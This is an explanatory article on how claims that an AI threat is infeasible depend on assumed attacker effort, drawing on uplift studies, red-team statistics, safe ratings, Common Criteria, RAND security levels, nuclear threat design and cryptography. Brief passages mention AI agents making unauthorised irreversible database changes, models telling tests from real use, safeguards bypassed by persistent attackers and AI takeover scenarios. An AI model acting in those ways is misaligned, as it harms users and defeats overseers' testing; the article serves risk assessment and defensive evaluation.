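# Arguments that an AI threat is infeasible, and the attacker effort they assume

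## What does it mean to call an AI threat infeasible?

An infeasibility claim is a claim that a harmful outcome is impossible, or too hard, to bring about by a given route. Such claims are common in public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people argue that an amateur with a chatbot could not make a biological weapon. Others argue that software could not break into a well-defended network on its own, or that an AI system could not take power from humans who are able to switch it off. AI companies make similar judgements when they decide whether a new system is safe to release. Each of these is a prediction that an attempt would fail. Whether it is true usually depends on who tries and how hard, which the people making the prediction often do not specify.

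### The systems and the two kinds of threat

Most of the systems at issue run on large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and write text or code in reply to a prompt. An agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks, using tools, with what the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls "relatively little human intervention". An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter because its trained parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, have been published. Its developer cannot withdraw it afterward. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a system causing harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they are easier to remove from an open-weight model. A red team is a group that looks for a system's weaknesses and for ways to misuse it.

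Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is a harmless example of how researchers measure it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, randomly split eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and gave each team a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. This figure is rough because it comes from two teams on a single day. The organisers also gave the other team a hint about connecting to the robot, and the gap may have been wider without it.

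Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and small shortfalls compound. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives the example of a tester who loses 10% of a model's ability on each of nine separate settings, which leaves about 39% (0.9⁹). Settings interact in practice, so this figure is only a rough guide. Average scores can also mislead, because a dangerous ability matters even if it appears only under favourable conditions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) treats the most a model can do under such conditions as a separate thing to measure.

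In misuse, the attacker is a person using AI as a tool, whereas in a takeover it is the AI system itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between malicious use and "loss of control", where systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An argument against one threat may not apply to the other. For example, the argument that a lone amateur lacks hands-on laboratory skill does not apply to an AI system that could pay someone who has it.

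### Five claims under one word

"Infeasible" can mean that mathematics or physics rules out the outcome. No beginner, national laboratory or future AI could build a radio that plays a broadcast before the station has sent it. The evidence for such a claim is a proof or a well-tested physical law, and the attacker's effort makes no difference. Such laws are seldom overturned, so the argument is more likely to fail where it applies the law to the threat, because the law may rule out one method of attack but not another. Few arguments about AI are of this type, though people sometimes state the others with the same finality.

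Much more often, the claim is that the outcome would take too much work. Cryptographers make such claims openly. *Security strength*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term as a number tied to the work required to break a system. In 1977, the inventors of the RSA encryption method offered $100 to anyone who could read a coded message, which required splitting a 129-digit number into its two prime factors. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years with the technology of the day, according to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*. Cook's *Looking back at Martin Gardner’s RSA article* makes clear that the estimate was for a slightly smaller number. A group factored the 129-digit number in 1994. The effort took eight months, about 600 volunteers and the equivalent of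 some 750 computers, according to Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered*.

That comes to 500 computer-years. If Rivest had one machine in mind, the extra machines account for a factor of 750, and the remaining factor of roughly 80 trillion comes from better mathematics, faster computers and any error in the estimate. A cost claim therefore needs an estimate for the cheapest known method and a budget to compare it with. The claim becomes false when somebody finds a cheaper method, prices fall, or the attacker has more money or more helpers than expected.

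A claim that today's models cannot do something applies only to the models available when it is made. Before the robot-dog experiment in August 2025, Anthropic tested whether its best model, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the tasks alone. It could not, and got stuck on connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a repeat of the test the following year with Claude Opus 4.7. The new model took under ten minutes to do the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the faster team. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve the models' robotics. The new model still could not nudge the ball home with any control, so part of the old claim remained true.

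Evidence for a claim about today's models has to come from a current model and a serious attempt to elicit its capabilities, and published research often has neither. Among more than 12,000 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could place on a capability index, the median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap shrinks to 3.52 points for the 746 papers that gave the date of their tests, so guessed dates may explain part of the larger gap. They also estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. They did not rerun any of the tests, so it is unknown how many of the conclusions would change.

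Bengio and colleagues, for example, claim that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. They drew on evidence published before December 2025, so the claim describes models that are now a year old. They also warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability, and a claim about current models could be wrong even at the time of testing.

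Some people accept that the harm is feasible but deny that AI adds anything to existing means. The risk a model does add is called marginal risk. To support the denial, a researcher has to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't, and the result depends on who those people are. An expert may gain little from help that greatly extends what a beginner can do, while a beginner may be unable to use advice that saves an expert a month. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that laboratories that assume different attackers are each measuring "a delta against a different zero". The baseline also changes over time. If "existing means" include last year's models, each new release can add very little while the total added risk keeps growing.

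Another claim is that defences would stop the attack. This is hard to support because it has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) discusses defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system go wrong. Other researchers had quickly shown most of these defences to be ineffective, often because the inventors had tested them only against attacks designed for older defences. Good evidence for a defence comes from people who know how it works and try as hard as they can to beat it. Even where defences improve, the result depends on how persistent the attacker is. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past AI safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A claim about defences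 can also fail because the attacker avoids them, for instance by switching to an open-weight model that lacks them.

### The parts of an adversary model

All of these claims except the one about nature need an adversary model, which explicitly describes the attacker they cover. Security researchers usually call it a threat model, and Carlini and colleagues argue that without one a security claim is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. Every defence fails if the attacker may do anything, including rewriting the system from inside, while a defender who may dismiss each successful attack as unrealistic can never be shown to be wrong.

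Zhang describes an attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Budgets range from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Whether an attack is infeasible also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, what they learn from each failure, what access they have to the model, and whether they have to work in secret.

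The role of each part is easier to see in a harmless claim, such as "A beginner cannot build a working radio with a chatbot's help."

| Part of the adversary model | What it covers | For the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | What the attacker can do with tools and with the AI | Has the beginner ever soldered, or used a chatbot for a practical job? |
| Prior knowledge | What the attacker knows about the subject at the start | Can the beginner read a circuit diagram? |
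| People | How many take part and how they divide the work | One person, or one person and nine friends? |
| Money | What the attacker can spend | One cheap kit, or spares for every part? |
| Equipment | Tools and workspace within reach | A kitchen table, or a school workshop? |
| Time | How long the effort can go on | An afternoon, or a year? |
| Number of attempts | How often the attacker can start again | Does one burnt component end the project? |
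| Feedback between attempts | What a failure reveals about its cause | Only silence, or a meter that locates the bad joint? |
| Access to the model | Which model, how much use, what limits | A free chatbot with a daily cap, or the best one, checking photographs of the circuit? |
| Need for secrecy | Whether the attacker must hide the work | May the beginner ask at the local radio club? |

The claim that a beginner can't build a radio with a chatbot's help is probably true of most people if they have only one afternoon, since buying the parts could take half of it. It is probably false if they have a year. They could build a radio that doesn't work, describe the problem to the chatbot, order a new part and try again, and by the third or fourth radio they would have some experience. Nine friends would also improve the odds, because one of them may already know how to solder, and ten people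 can build ten radios at the same time when only one has to work. The chatbot is the same in all three cases. The claim also needs to specify what counts as a working radio, since a set that picks up one strong local station is much easier to build than a good receiver.

Secrecy can outweigh several of the other parts. The team that solved the RSA challenge recruited its 600 volunteers by asking over the internet, which a criminal group could hardly do.

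It also matters whether the claim is about the attackers people worry about. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI in cyberattacks, reports a score of nine out of nine for an AI system that used tools its designers had refined for months, and zero out of nine for a model working autonomously. The paper accepts much of the argument that the typical attacker, who has no such tools, is harmless, but objects that policy in this area targets state-aligned groups and organised crime, which have the necessary expertise.

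### "Nobody managed it" and "nobody could manage it"

Suppose a hundred beginners each spend a four-hour afternoon trying to build a radio with a chatbot's help, and none of the radios works. Together they have spent 400 hours. One person working eight hours a week for a year would also spend about 400 hours, but nearly all of them would come after the point where each beginner stopped. The trial is therefore good evidence about what a beginner can do in an afternoon, but almost no evidence about what one could do in a year. A trial in which everyone fails supports the claim that an attacker could not succeed only if the participants try about as hard as that attacker would, and for about as long without a break in their learning.

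A trial can miss rare successes even when it matches the attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. An attacker who deliberately searches for the failure may find it much sooner.

In one small real example, neither human team got its robot dog to fetch the ball autonomously within the day, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed at the same task the following year. But Ilie and colleagues mention that one of their researchers, who had more robotics experience than the volunteers, had programmed a robot to do it.

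## How do repeated attempts and many attackers change the odds?

The hundred beginners with their radios had one afternoon each. An attacker who can keep trying has better odds, because the chance of at least one success grows with each attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

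Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%. A hundred attempts all fail only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 299 attempts the chance passes 95%. A 99% failure rate is therefore a good reason to dismiss an attacker who will try once, but not one who will try every day for a year.

The same arithmetic applies to accidents. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave AI agents office tasks in a simulated company and compared the database before and after each run to check for damage, meaning an irreversible change the agent had no authority to make. No task led to damage on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on only one of its twenty tasks, in 5 runs out of 32, so a single test of that task would miss the problem 84% of the time. Ten runs at that rate would produce damage at least once about 82% of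 the time.

### Attempts that share a cause of failure

The formula assumes independent attempts, and it can badly overstate the danger when they aren't. Suppose nine attackers in ten can never succeed and the tenth succeeds on 10% of attempts, so the average is still 1% per attempt. If one randomly chosen attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance of a success is only about 10%, which is the chance of picking the capable one. If 100 randomly chosen attackers make one attempt each, it is 63% again. Both cases have the same average success rate and number of attempts, so those figures are not much use without knowing how the attempts are divided among attackers.

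When p varies between attackers, the correct method is to calculate each attacker's chance of failing every attempt, then average those chances. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does this for language models that make many attempts at a set of problems. The average can fall slowly as attempts increase. If everybody had a 50% chance per attempt, nine failures in a row would happen once in 512 times. If success rates were instead spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which has the same average, it would happen once in ten. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this slow decline to problems with success rates close to zero, which the model keeps failing long after it has solved the others.

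Repeated attempts don't help an attacker who lacks something essential and has no means of getting it. But a sceptic who relies on this has to show that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero for that attacker and will stay zero, which is a much stronger claim than that p is small.

### Learning, and the price of failing

Attackers also learn from failure, so p can rise. Suppose it starts at 1% and goes up by one percentage point after every failed attempt. Ten attempts then give a 43% chance of success, compared with just under 10% if the attacker learns nothing.

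Some people and groups do learn in this way, but not all. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, studied 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the ventures of about 250,000 start-up innovators, and 170,350 attacks by terrorist organisations. In all three datasets, the last failure before a success was better on average than the first failure, although the start-up result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But runs of failure lasted longer than we would expect from either luck or steady learning, and a large group never succeeded.

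The people and organisations that never succeeded started at about the same level as those that eventually did, and made about as many attempts. But the two groups had begun to diverge by the second attempt, as those that would eventually succeed improved and took less and less time between attempts. Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which some people keep the parts of earlier attempts that worked, while others keep replacing them and stagnate. If they are right, an AI model that can diagnose a failed attempt could matter more to a persistent attacker than one that only helps with the first try.

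Failure can also end the campaign. The attacker may run out of money, get arrested or lose heart. Call the chance that a failed attempt has this effect c. The attacker eventually succeeds either by succeeding now, with probability p, or by failing, surviving the failure and succeeding later. If S is the chance of ever succeeding, then S = p + (1 − p)(1 − c)S, which gives

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)).

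The table shows the result when p is 1% and the attacker would otherwise go on for ever.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (c) | Average number of attempts | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% |

So even a modest chance (c) that a failure gets the attacker caught does a lot to protect the target, and "they would get caught" can be a better argument than "they would probably fail". But the argument is weak wherever the attacker can practise in private or fail unnoticed. It is also weaker if the attacker learns from failures. With c at 10%, an attacker whose chance of success rises by one percentage point after each failure has about a 37% chance of eventually succeeding, compared with 9% without learning.

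### The number of attackers

A thousand attackers with a 0.1% chance each will produce one success on average, even though any one of them will almost certainly fail. In general, the expected number of successes is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes times the average chance of success per attempt.

Unlike the chance of at least one success, the expected number of successes doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose all thousand attackers copy the same plan, which has a 0.1% chance of working for everyone and otherwise works for no one. The expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of any success drops from 63% with independent attempts to 0.1%, and if one attacker succeeds, all thousand do.

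In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use this multiplication, with harm per success as a fourth factor, to estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. In their models, AI raised all four factors, and none was consistently the main cause of the increase. They also asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI in one of the scenarios. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often they try, than about the chance of success. Some of that gap is expected because only the probability has an upper limit, but it also suggests that a debate about whether an attack would work may leave out the numbers experts are least sure of. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

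A single average for all attackers can hide where the risk comes from. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula but multiplies volume, success and harm for each route to harm, then adds the results. It also sorts attackers into five tiers, from the many people with little skill to state-level operators.

Whether novices or experts carry out more successful attacks depends partly on how many steps an attack has. If 1,000 novices each have a 50% chance of completing any given step, and ten experts each have a 90% chance, one attempt per person at a ten-step attack would produce, on average, about one success among the novices and 3.5 among the experts. With three steps, the averages would be 125 and about seven. *Who Should We Fear More*, a simple mathematical model of biological risk, shows the same pattern: powerful actors are the most likely to be responsible when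 an attack needs many steps, but weaker ones can quickly overtake them as the number falls. A tool that removes steps could therefore change which group is more dangerous, which is relevant to a long dispute among biosecurity specialists over whether to worry more about novices or experts.

### What a run of failures proves

Testers often report that every attempt failed. After n failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The limit is the success rate that would produce n straight failures only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

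Thirty failures therefore allow a success rate near 10% (9.5% by the exact calculation). At that rate, an attacker who also gets thirty attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that an attacker's overall chance is below 5%, testers need about 58 straight failures for every attempt the attacker gets. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that is roughly 5,800 failures. These figures assume that the tests are independent and that each is as good as a real attempt.

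Repeated attempts are often not independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. Prompts that are variations of one another also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, so a set of 520 carries about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

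Kaur accepts that clean results can still be informative. For a harm that would show up in 1% of trials, 299 independent trials bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Skilled testing can also provide strong evidence with very few trials. Suppose a red team's campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable go up ninefold. If the campaign would instead succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model, with the 90% figure unchanged, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. To find the 90% figure, testers have to try their methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report how well their tests do against them.

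A limit on known failures also leaves out kinds of failure nobody has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to put an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal a new kind of failure. This limit holds even if the developer checks it after each test and stops as soon as the number looks good, whereas an ordinary confidence limit would lose its guarantee. But the method needs tests that resemble real use, or that differ from it in a known way, and attackers do not behave like ordinary users.

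### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

Uplift studies look for a difference between two groups. In a null result, the researchers find no statistically significant difference, meaning that chance alone could fairly easily have produced a gap as large as the one they saw. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. *Replication of null results* explains that at 80% power, a real effect of the assumed size still produces a null result 20% of the time.

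Statistical power is often far lower when success is rare. If a model doubles people's success rate from 5% to 10%, a standard test comparing 100 people who have the model with 100 who don't would detect the improvement only about a quarter of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 430 people in each group. Yet that improvement would double the expected number of successes among a large pool of attackers.

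*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that studies of harmful uplift should have at least 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. In the invented example, reaching that power would take more than 700 people per group. The largest public laboratory trial with novices had 153 participants in total, and its report, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that low completion rates limited the trial's power.

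Researchers can produce positive evidence that an effect is too small to matter. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends an equivalence test, among other methods. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect they would care about, then test whether the data rule out anything that large. Halsey's invented example compares the heart rates of deer when walking and when rutting, and treats a difference under 10 beats a minute as too small to matter. An ordinary test finds no significant difference. If the data also exclude differences of 10 beats or more in both directions, the researcher can conclude that there is no meaningful difference. Otherwise, the study is inconclusive and needs more data.

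*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding. It estimates that 76–85% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, while only 4–8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real one. None of the 599 specified the smallest effect that would matter.

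### The numbers that claims leave out

Reports on AI safety tests have similar gaps. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine disclosures gave enough information to judge how much the trials depended on one another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state what an uplift study had the power to show. It also recommends paying participants in a way that makes them about as motivated as the determined people in the threat model.

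The attacker's side of the calculation is missing even more often. Developers typically test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and add safeguards if it has. Murray and colleagues criticise this practice because it never measures the risk itself. A capability test can help to estimate p, but not how many people will try or how often. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one developer for listing its elicitation methods without comparing them with the effort that likely attackers would make. Even in a careful model, it is easy to overlook what attackers lose when an attempt fails. The formula that Murray and colleagues use has no separate term for this loss, so it can enter only through the estimate of how many attempts each attacker makes in a year.

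## How do security engineers describe the attacker they plan for?

Engineers in several older fields routinely provide the details that AI safety reports leave out. People who build safes, certify smart cards, guard nuclear plants or design ciphers assume that some attacker could defeat their protections, so they specify which attackers they expect to stop, and often for how long.

### Safe ratings

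A burglary rating for a safe specifies a set of tools and a number of minutes. Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), a US standard also known as UL 687, defines classes such as TL-15, for safes that resist tools for 15 minutes, and TRTL-30, for safes that resist tools and cutting torches for 30 minutes. For these two classes, testers attack only the door and front face, so the ratings don't cover attacks on the other five sides. Classes that end in X6 cover all six sides.

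The minutes are net working time, which counts only the time a tool is touching the safe, according to Safe and Vault Store, a retailer. Real burglars take far longer because they pause and change tools.

*Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains that safe ratings look low because testers assume the attacker has skill, the best equipment on the market and laboratory conditions. The best commercial ratings are for only 15, 30 and 60 minutes. Some US government containers have a forced-entry rating of zero, yet opening one in the field may take an hour or more and attract a lot of attention.

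A safe only has to resist attack until someone responds to the alarm, so a thirty-minute rating is enough when guards arrive within ten minutes but of little use when nobody comes for days.

The required resistance time also depends on whether the attacker needs secrecy. Blaze distinguishes surreptitious entry, which leaves no evidence, from covert entry, which leaves evidence that only an expert would notice, and forced entry, which is obvious. One class of US government vault door has to resist surreptitious entry for 20 person-hours, covert entry for 30 person-minutes and forced entry for 10 person-minutes. The required time is 120 times as long for an attacker who must leave no trace as for one who doesn't care. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021) defines a threat by the number of attackers as well as by the tools and the sophistication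 of the attack.

Blaze warns that a safe's rating is not a guaranteed minimum, since a better tool could appear after the test. The rating is mainly useful for comparing safes. Blaze still considers the attack models for safes far more sophisticated than those in computer science, and suggests this may be because the field has a long history and fairly stable technology. AI is a young field, and its technology changes quickly.

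### The Common Criteria score

Governments use an international scheme called Common Criteria to certify the security of products such as smart cards. Its evaluators score each possible attack by the effort it needs, and they call this score the attack potential. Under the scheme's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), they assign points for five factors and add them up.

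| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 17 for six months, 19 for longer |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
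| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made, 9 for several kinds of custom-made |

An attacker with Basic potential could carry out an attack whose total is below 10. A total of 10 to 13 requires Enhanced-Basic potential, 14 to 19 requires Moderate, 20 to 24 requires High, and 25 or more is Beyond High.

Suppose an evaluator finds a way to forge the payment card for a staff canteen. The forgery would take an expert (6 points) three weeks (4), using design documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), moderate access to the cards (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 21, so the attack requires High potential. If there is no easier attack, the card resists attackers with up to Moderate potential.

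Suppose an AI model lets a merely proficient person do the same work in a week. Expertise drops to 3 points and time to 1, for a total of 15. The card now resists attackers only up to Enhanced-Basic, even though the card itself hasn't changed. An evaluator could express uplift as the number of points a model takes off the score of the easiest attack.

The table also gives persistence a lot of weight. An attack that takes a layman more than six months, with public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, scores 19. An attack that a team of experts could finish in a day with several kinds of custom-made equipment scores 17 if the other factors are the same. The amateur's slow attack therefore counts as slightly harder than the experts' quick one. Both are in the Moderate band, so a product vulnerable to either would fail a test against Moderate attackers. The scale stops at six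 months, so an attack that takes ten years also gets 19 points for time. The score doesn't depend on how many people are likely to try.

Evaluators also look only for attacks up to a chosen level. FMV, Sweden's defence procurement agency, gives the example of an evaluation that assures resistance to Basic attackers. It would not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or higher, and the evaluator has to report remaining weaknesses only if they are one level up, at Enhanced-Basic. A certificate that lists no serious weaknesses may therefore mean that nobody looked for weaknesses that are harder to exploit. The result is good if the buyer knows which level the evaluators tested, but it is misleading to shorten it to "certified secure" in a sales pitch.

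Evaluators adapt the factors to the product. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists access to samples of the device as a separate factor. An attacker with ten samples can ruin nine while learning how to attack the device, so this factor comes closest to measuring the number of attempts.

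### RAND's five grades of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the US research organisation RAND, grades the operations that attackers could mount, whereas Common Criteria scores an attack. The weights are a model's trained parameters, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its developer's safeguards. The report defines five operational capacity levels (OC1 to OC5), each roughly equivalent to a certain number of people working for a set time and on a set budget.

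| Level | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with broad security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
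| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied expertise | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

The budget rises a million-fold from top to bottom, so the claim that hackers could not steal the weights may hold for OC1 but not for OC4. RAND matched each grade with a security level. For example, a system at security level 3 can probably stop OC3 operations. A developer can then say which grade it is ready for, and outsiders can ask for evidence about that grade.

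The levels describe operations rather than groups, which is useful because knowing who an attacker is is not enough to predict how hard they will try. The same intelligence agency could mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how much it wants what each has. The budgets understate the strongest attackers' resources because they count only spending on the particular operation, not infrastructure built up over decades.

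Biosecurity specialists also sort attackers into classes, though with more attention to laboratory skill. In either field, it becomes harder to grade attackers by the number of people involved once AI does much of the work. One person who directs a thousand competent AI agents on $10,000 has an OC2 budget but perhaps the labour of a much higher class. It would be safer to grade such a person by the work they can get done than by head count.

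### What a nuclear operator does not have to stop

Regulators give the operator of a nuclear power plant a design basis threat, a description of the attackers whom the site's defences must withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011) defines it as the attributes and characteristics of possible insiders and outsiders against whom the operator designs and evaluates its protection. The state is responsible for any threat beyond that, because a company can't be expected to repel a foreign army.

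In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general outline of the design basis threat and keeps the details secret. The outline includes well-trained, dedicated attackers in one or more groups, possible help from an insider, and cyberattacks. Under a separate rule, operators need not protect a plant against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. Inspectors test the defences at least once every three years with mock attacks by a force that plays the attackers in the design basis threat.

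This arrangement makes "secure" a testable claim and makes clear who is responsible when an attacker is too strong for the operator. If an AI developer leaves the most capable states out of its security plans, and no government has agreed to deal with them, nobody is responsible for defending against them.

The weak point is deciding how capable an attacker to plan for, because the operator must pay for defences against every attacker up to that limit. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its design basis threat. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the process in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) and found that the commission's staff had made some changes after the industry objected. This made it appear that the threat was based on what companies considered reasonable and feasible to defend against. An explicit adversary model can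 still describe too weak an attacker if it is based on the defences operators can afford.

### How cryptographers put a price on infeasibility

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, which set out six requirements for a military cipher. The most famous, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system should stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of everything except the key. Armies lose equipment and soldiers talk, but changing a key is easy. Cryptographers therefore assume from the start that the attacker knows everything about the method. Another requirement was that a cipher should be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematics. This is a claim that breaking the cipher would take an infeasible amount of effort, which later cryptographers learned to quantify.

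The work factor is the amount of computation an attack needs, which cryptographers usually write as a power of two. A system with 128-bit security takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break by the best known method. A machine that did a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years, and a billion such machines would still need about 11,000 years. This is beyond almost any attacker's budget, so cryptographers can often ignore the differences between a criminal and a state when they discuss the mathematics. However, a better method of attack could reduce the number of steps needed.

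The RSA challenge shows how a better method can make an estimate of attacker effort far too high. In 1977, Rivest estimated that solving the challenge would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers solved it in 1994 after eight months of work. Sharing the work among many computers accounts for little of the difference. The estimate failed because it assumed a slower method than the one the volunteers used, the quadratic sieve, which is a way of factoring large numbers that the mathematician Carl Pomerance invented in 1981.

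The estimate of 40 quadrillion years was probably far too high even when it was made. *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1978) estimated that factoring a 200-digit number, a much harder problem, would take 3.8 billion years at one operation per microsecond, about one ten-millionth as long. The paper recommended 200-digit numbers for real use. A research group factored one in 2005, so this more careful estimate also failed, 11 years after the famous one.

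AI models have begun to find better attack methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model developed and verified the result in about 60 hours. Anthropic estimates that the attack on the smallest version now takes 2³⁸ operations instead of 2⁶⁴, or about 67 million times less work. For the next version up, the estimate fell even further, from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations, but the attack would still take about ten million years at a billion billion operations a second. The attack now takes little computation against the smallest version but remains impractical against the larger ones, a difference that a headline about whether AI had "broken" HAWK would not show.

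### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published several results about lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two NIST standards use it to protect data against future quantum computers: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. The main result was a new quantum attack on the kind of problem both standards rely on.

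The Cryptography Incident Review Group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The group found that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on the two standards, though even those are far beyond practical reach, and it called the scale "galactic". Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to attack the smallest versions. The attack would also need a large quantum computer, and a quantum operation takes far more resources than an ordinary one.

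The attack can be a major advance and still need much more computation than older attacks because the result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how fast the required computation grows as the problem gets bigger. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears when one measure of size, the degree, is extremely large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more components of that size.

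For a fixed number of components, the running time grows as n to the power of O(log n), where n is the degree and the O stands for an unknown constant multiplier. If n = 256 and logarithms are to base 2, a multiplier of 1 gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, while a multiplier of 16 gives 2¹⁰²⁴. A rich organisation could carry out the first attack, but nobody could ever carry out the second. Because the same formula fits both, cryptographers have to work out how much computation an attack would take for the sizes in actual use.

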